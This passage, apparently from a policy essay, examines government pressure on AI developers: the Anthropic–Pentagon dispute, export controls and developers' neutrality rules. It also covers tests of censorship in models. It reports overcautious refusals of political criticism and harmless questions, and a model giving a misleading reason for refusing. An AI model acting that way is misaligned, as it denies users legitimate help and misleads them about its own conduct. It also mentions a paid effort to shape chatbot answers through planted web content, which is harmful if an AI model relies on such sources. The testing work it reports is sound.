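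Lin noted that the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years, and that the private emails had stayed polite. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after newspapers reported the dispute, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". According to Michael's memorandum, the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

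The date of Amodei's statement cannot settle this, because he rejected the contract term and criticised the government's position at the same time. Michael's memorandum, the Pentagon's official analysis of the risk, is better evidence. It listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among its reasons, which is hard to reconcile with Katsas's finding of no connection at all. But Hegseth had also said on 24 February, before Amodei made his statement, what would happen if Anthropic refused. Signing would probably have spared the company.

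Lin rejected that last point. Government lawyers had told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the terms of its contract, and she took this as an admission that signing would not have helped. This is one of her weaker arguments, because the lawyers raised that worry months later and it is little evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because Lin ruled on more than the designation. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why agencies with no part in national security had to stop or why contractors could not buy it for unrelated work. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

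The difference would matter if officials wanted an assistant to describe a war in their terms. They could write the demand into a contract and, relying on Katsas, call any punishment for refusing it a business decision. That argument might well succeed for the government's own copy of a model, but it should fail if the demand also covered the public version. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make health groups adopt its position on prostitution as their own in return for funding. *Vullo* supports the same conclusion, and Lin cited it when she rejected the argument that a dispute over business terms involves no speech.

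### The dissent and the petition for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words beside it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only hostile acts carried out by deception. She did not think Congress meant the act to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also worried that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

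Henderson thought the act did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide whether the government had punished speech. Anthropic cannot count on her vote on that question, because in April she joined the order that described the company's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

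Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when the statute itself described the threats Congress had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling gives officials a way to coerce suppliers. The majority's reading fits the words "any person" and "otherwise manipulate", but it fits the rest of the list less well, because Congress would have had little need to mention sabotage if any deliberate limit on a product were enough.

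On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

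Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's ruling does not change that, because the two designations are "distinct agency actions", as the government argued in a filing quoted by MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The government has also appealed Lin's temporary March order. Both sides had asked the appeals court in that case to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

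### What refusing cost Anthropic

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures before Lin blocked the measures in March. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The company made that estimate for its lawsuit, so it had a strong incentive to make the figures high. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her order had been protecting the company.

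Anthropic had advantages that a smaller developer would lack. The government still wanted its technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one filed a brief supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

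The military still got AI on terms it preferred after Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater", though he was angry and describing a rival's contract. Hegseth had said on 24 February that he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto. A developer that rejects a demand about its assistant's answers could likewise lose the business to a competitor that accepts, even if a court later sides with the developer.

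### The models withdrawn in June

The February and March measures affected Anthropic's business with the government and its contractors, while a June measure affected its other customers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The company restored them on 1 July.

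Export controls let the government require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. They suit weapons parts and computer chips, which cross a border once. An online model serves people in many countries at the same time, so a developer that cannot reliably separate its foreign users from its domestic ones may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

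The same month, a presidential order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government had asked it to, and developers know from June what may happen if they refuse such a request.

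An official who disliked an assistant's account of a war could find this power more useful than a blacklist. Officials can cite a model's technical abilities in an export order without mentioning its answers, which would make the real motive hard to prove in court. The power also works quickly. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, and Lin took 17 days after Anthropic sued to block the measures against it, even with Trump's and Hegseth's own posts as evidence.

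## Developers' neutrality rules and how models behave in practice

In 1956 the BBC's governors could let Gaitskell answer Eden partly because the main parties had accepted the rule on such replies before the war began. A few AI developers have written rules in advance for how their assistants should handle political disputes. A developer could point to these rules if an official demanded a different account of a war. But the rules deal mostly with peacetime controversies such as taxes. Tests also show that models are less critical of some governments than of others.

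### What the rules ask for

OpenAI (2025) sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a long public document that it trains its models to follow. Under the October 2025 edition, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources for factual questions. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should normally explain the arguments without taking a side, but it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where people hold several views, it should make the best case for each and give more space to those with wider acceptance and stronger evidence.

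Those two measures can conflict in wartime, when most people in a country may accept an account that the evidence contradicts. The Model Spec does not state whose acceptance counts, but it warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

OpenAI also regards refusing to discuss a divisive subject as "a form of agenda". One of its examples is a question about Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in 1989. OpenAI marks both a flat refusal and an answer that praises the square as a cultural landmark without mentioning the killings as wrong. The rule therefore covers omission (soft censorship) as well as refusal (hard censorship).

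The duty to obey the law ranks above objectivity, and neither users nor business customers can switch it off. Objectivity is a default that both can change. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should do so even though the user may not know about the instruction. A defence ministry that built an assistant on OpenAI's technology could probably have it argue the ministry's case in the same way, as long as this did not break OpenAI's separate ban on some kinds of deception.

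OpenAI holds its own product, ChatGPT, to a stricter standard. Outsiders may not customise it in ways that introduce bias, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises not to intentionally compromise its objectivity through system prompts. The company's *Model Release Notes* list two updates to the Model Spec since October 2025. The summaries mention no change to the rules on objectivity or local law, but the August 2026 update clarified how a model should handle a false premise, such as the one in a question about why Ukraine staged a massacre.

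Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, all of whom serve people with opposing politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words and keep its opinions on heated political issues to itself. This reticence applies when people disagree about values or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid damaging the institutions that support public debate, and should treat concealment as a sign that someone may be using power illegitimately.

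xAI has taken a looser approach. The instructions it published for Grok in 2025 told the assistant to consult sources from all parties on current events, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. xAI can rewrite such instructions in minutes, so they bind it less than a rule it has trained into a model.

None of the three developers' texts explains how an assistant should treat casualty figures from a government at war, or what to call a province that two armies claim. They also say little about operational secrecy. OpenAI forbids detailed, actionable instructions for harming people. That rule would cover help with attacking a ship, but it does not clearly cover a question about where the ship is. The developers' rules give officials who have a sound military reason for a request no procedure like the one in the American code of 1942.

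### Local law and secret requests

OpenAI says its models should follow applicable law, including local law. If a law forces the model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in every affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. The model must also identify anything it adds because of a law. British broadcasters did something similar in 1988, when they used captions to tell viewers that the government had banned a speaker's voice.

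OpenAI's rule on local law covers only "legal requirements", not informal requests such as a phone call from a minister. If OpenAI agreed to such a request and played down civilian deaths, it would break its own rule on objectivity, but the rule on local law would not require it to tell users. The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions about what people may post. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) recommends that developers tell users about informal government pressure as well as formal orders.

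A censor may also forbid disclosure of what was withheld. Israeli editors, for example, may not tell readers what the military censor has cut. If the same ban applied to an assistant, OpenAI could not both obey the law and inform its users, and the Model Spec does not resolve that conflict. OpenAI could avoid it by leaving the country, but users would then be left with more compliant assistants, as in Russia.

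OpenAI may soon have to apply these rules in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government, adapted to the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* cites a source who said the UAE wanted a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42 is led by the president's brother, the national security adviser. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the country and notify users when local law limited an answer.

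OpenAI's statement on local versions allows them to change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The Model Spec is less strict, because it makes an exception for legal compliance and protects only rules above the lowest rank from local changes. The rule that no topic is off limits has the lowest rank, so a local version might be allowed to avoid a subject, although a more general passage in the Model Spec also counts refusal as a way of steering users.

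The difference could matter for the civil war in Sudan. UN experts have examined accusations that the UAE armed one side, which the UAE denies. An official assistant that declined to discuss the accusations would probably suit the Emirati government almost as well as one that repeated the denial.

### Who killed the civilians in Bucha?

Satellite pictures from mid-March 2022 show bodies lying in Yablunska Street in Bucha, where journalists later found them. Russian troops did not leave the town until around the end of that month, yet Russia says that Ukraine staged the scene after they left. By that December, the UN human rights office had documented the killing of 73 civilians in the town. If someone asks an assistant who killed the civilians in Bucha, it could follow one of four policies.

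An AI assistant could refuse to answer questions about a war, as Yandex's assistant did in 2024. If ChatGPT refused, it would break OpenAI's rule that no topic is off limits, unless a law required the refusal and the model said so. A business that uses the same model for a recipe app may limit it to cooking, so a user can't infer anything about the war from a refusal there.

An assistant that only presents both sides would report that Ukraine blames Russian troops and Russia blames Ukraine. This answer treats a factual question as a dispute over values and leaves out the photographs, which an undecided reader most needs. A developer may still like it because neither government can say that the assistant ignored its account. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reject this kind of balance when the evidence is clear.

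An answer based on the evidence would name Russian troops as the killers, explain how investigators know, and mention Russia's denial. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules call for this answer by default. That answer was harder to give on 2 April 2022, when the first photographs had just appeared and a careful assistant would have had to say how much was uncertain. Governments usually publish their accounts of an attack before anyone has investigated it. These rules also depend on evidence that a state can withhold, as the satellite companies' restrictions on pictures of Iran and the Gulf show.

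The fourth policy is to give the official line, as Alice did in Russian by 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic permits this as a default, though a user may ask either company's assistant to set out the Russian case. If a Russian law required ChatGPT to say that Ukraine staged the massacre, the assistant would have to label the statement, under the Model Spec, as added for legal reasons, which would defeat the law's purpose.

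| Answer | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | xAI's 2025 instructions for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Only if a law or a business customer's instructions require it | Discouraged, but a business may limit topics | Not clearly covered |
| Both sides, no conclusion | No, when the evidence is clear | No, when the evidence is clear | Possible, since it consults all parties |
| Finding from evidence | The default | The default | Allowed if substantiated |
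| Official line as fact | Not by default; legal additions need a label | Not by default | Not if unsubstantiated |

The rules would produce a good answer about Bucha because the evidence is strong. They help less when two armies blame each other for a strike on a hospital and the model has to judge which sources are reliable.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

A government can also write its own definition of neutrality. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be a neutral tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies must put these principles into their contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer broke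 the principles, the developer may have to pay for removing the model.

The order's purpose is reasonable, because a tax office should not use an assistant that lectures the public, and a buyer may ask for accuracy. The order also acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. It lets developers put political judgements in a model's answers if users ask for them or can easily see them, which rewards companies that publish their rules.

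The government both buys the models and judges whether they comply with the order. The order does not mention war, but an official could call an unflattering account of an American air strike a partisan judgement. The developer would answer that it was following the principle of truthfulness, and the agency would be the first to decide who was right. The Media Research Center had already treated balanced answers about Hegseth's contract demands as bias against the military. Developers have a financial reason to avoid such disputes by softening answers before anyone complains.

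An American court could still review a cancelled contract, whereas Chinese developers must satisfy the state before they can offer an assistant to the public.

### China's approval rules and their effects

China's August 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu explain that the state delegates censorship to companies and then checks the companies. Developers must use lawful training data, and must screen and retrain models to prevent illegal content. The internet regulator has also sent teams to audit how models answer politically sensitive questions. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing process.

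"Harming the nation's image" could cover almost any critical account of a war, which encourages developers to block too much.

Pan and Xu drew their 145 questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones and usually wrote less when they did answer. Some also got the facts wrong. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that part of the test.

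BaiChuan refused most often, but only about 8% of its answers were completely inaccurate, which is within the range for the American models. A developer can therefore satisfy a censor by blocking questions, without training its model to give many false answers. DeepSeek's users faced both refusals and inaccurate answers. An outsider cannot be sure that every error was deliberate, because models also produce made-up answers when their training data contains little text about a subject.

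In the wrong answers, one model cast doubt on whether the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng was an activist. Another described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and left out the system that blocks foreign sites. A third identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Someone looking Liu up for the first time might not notice the mistake.

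Filters also catch harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription near it praises Mao Zedong. Ernie Bot, Baidu's assistant, sometimes told users to change the subject and then erased the whole conversation. The main test used a programming interface rather than the apps most people use, so it did not count such cases and may understate how much filtering ordinary users encounter.

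The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, all about subjects that China's censored search engine covers. This is consistent with the approval rules causing the gap, but does not prove that they do.

### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board asked whether censorship laws also affect people outside the countries that pass them. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It picked five places that punish criticism of their rulers (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

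For each place, the researchers chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and put seven requests to every model five times. Two requests were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved violence. All were in English and came from an address in Australia. The test produced 13,524 usable answers, and the software that sorted them into refusals and replies agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

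The models refused to write the flyer or limerick 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones. But for both groups, they refused to give an opinion 41% of the time and refused almost all the violent requests.

| Model | Refused criticism, permissive places | Refused criticism, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
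| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, but it refused about a quarter of the requests in each. These refusals appear to conflict with OpenAI's rules, which allow political persuasion aimed at a general audience. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Google's two models differed sharply from each other, so a single company-wide policy on foreign leaders is unlikely to explain their behaviour.

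Some models gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and said it couldn't write one about "any other political leader" either, but it wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause, but users may believe it and conclude that the assistant treats every leader alike.

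Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the king, which suggests that it had learned something about such laws. Other results fit this explanation less well. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Taiwan has no such law in force, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places.

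DeepSeek-V3.2 also seems to have been unusually cautious about Taiwan. The board's table on Taiwan appears to attach some results to the wrong models, since they match its other figures only if the model names are put back in alphabetical order. With that correction, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 25% of the requests about Taiwan and about 3% of those about the other permissive places. The models may have been reacting to how dangerous a subject sounds in their training text rather than to what the law says, but the board does not claim to know the cause.

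Models have some reason to be cautious, because a person in Thailand can go to prison for insulting the king, and a model that receives a request through an API may not know where the user is. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, they often cited the legal risk rather than any merit of the government. Still, a warning would serve the user better than a refusal, because an exile in Australia may have good reason to write a protest flyer.

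The test was not about war, and writing a protest flyer is different from answering a factual question. American assistants answered most of Policy Genome's questions about Ukraine correctly. The board's results are more relevant to someone who wants help writing an anti-war leaflet. If the pattern holds in wartime, assistants would give that person more help criticizing a government that tolerates criticism than one that jails its critics. Developers have released newer models since March, which could give quite different results.

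### Answers that change with the language

OpenAI's promise that a local version will not change the facts is hard to keep, because models learn different things from text in different languages. Pan and Xu asked every model except Ernie Bot their questions in both English and Chinese, and all of those models refused more often in Chinese. But refusal rates differed much less between languages within one model than between Chinese and American models, so the language of the question explains only part of the gap between the two groups.

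Other tests from 2026 found larger differences in the Chinese model GLM-Z1 and in Alice. A filter or fine-tuning aimed at one country's readers could produce these. Smaller differences may reflect what each language's websites contain. The Oversight Board used only English, which made its comparison cleaner but left out most people living under the laws it was studying.

A developer could compare its assistant's answers across languages before a war, when staff have time to find out why they differ.

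### Influence through text on the web

States affect what models learn by removing text from the web as well as adding it. Pan and Xu note that posts about protests and other collective action are largely missing from Chinese-language data after decades of deletion.

Filtering out state propaganda, as TildeOpen's developers did with Russian sources, reduces the weight of one government's account, but it cannot supply what Russian writers deleted or never dared to publish. The developer must also decide which sources count as propaganda, and people on the other side of a war will call that choice partisan. TildeOpen's developers at least published their choice and their reason, so critics can dispute both.

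Israel has paid for content meant to influence AI assistants, according to press reports on a 2025 filing with the US Justice Department. American law requires people who do publicity work for a foreign government to register and disclose their contracts. That September, Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered for work on Israel's behalf. The reports put the contract at $6 million and describe a plan to create websites and other material to affect how chatbots framed their answers. Most of the contract's content was meant for young Americans on social media. The contract is not evidence that any assistant's answers changed.

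The plan sought to control opinion through persuasion and compelled nobody. Companies use similar methods to rank higher in search results, and Israel's critics can publish websites too. The disclosure law makes this case unusually visible, but a reader who sees one of the websites cited in an AI assistant's answer may still not know who paid for it.

Developers' rules offer only partial protection. OpenAI tells its models to ignore instructions hidden in web pages unless someone with authority has approved them. Under that rule, an assistant would ignore a page's order to recommend a link. But an article that gives one government's version of a battle contains no instruction, so the model has to judge whether the source is reliable. Readers can make part of that judgement themselves if the assistant names the source and, where known, the government that paid for it.
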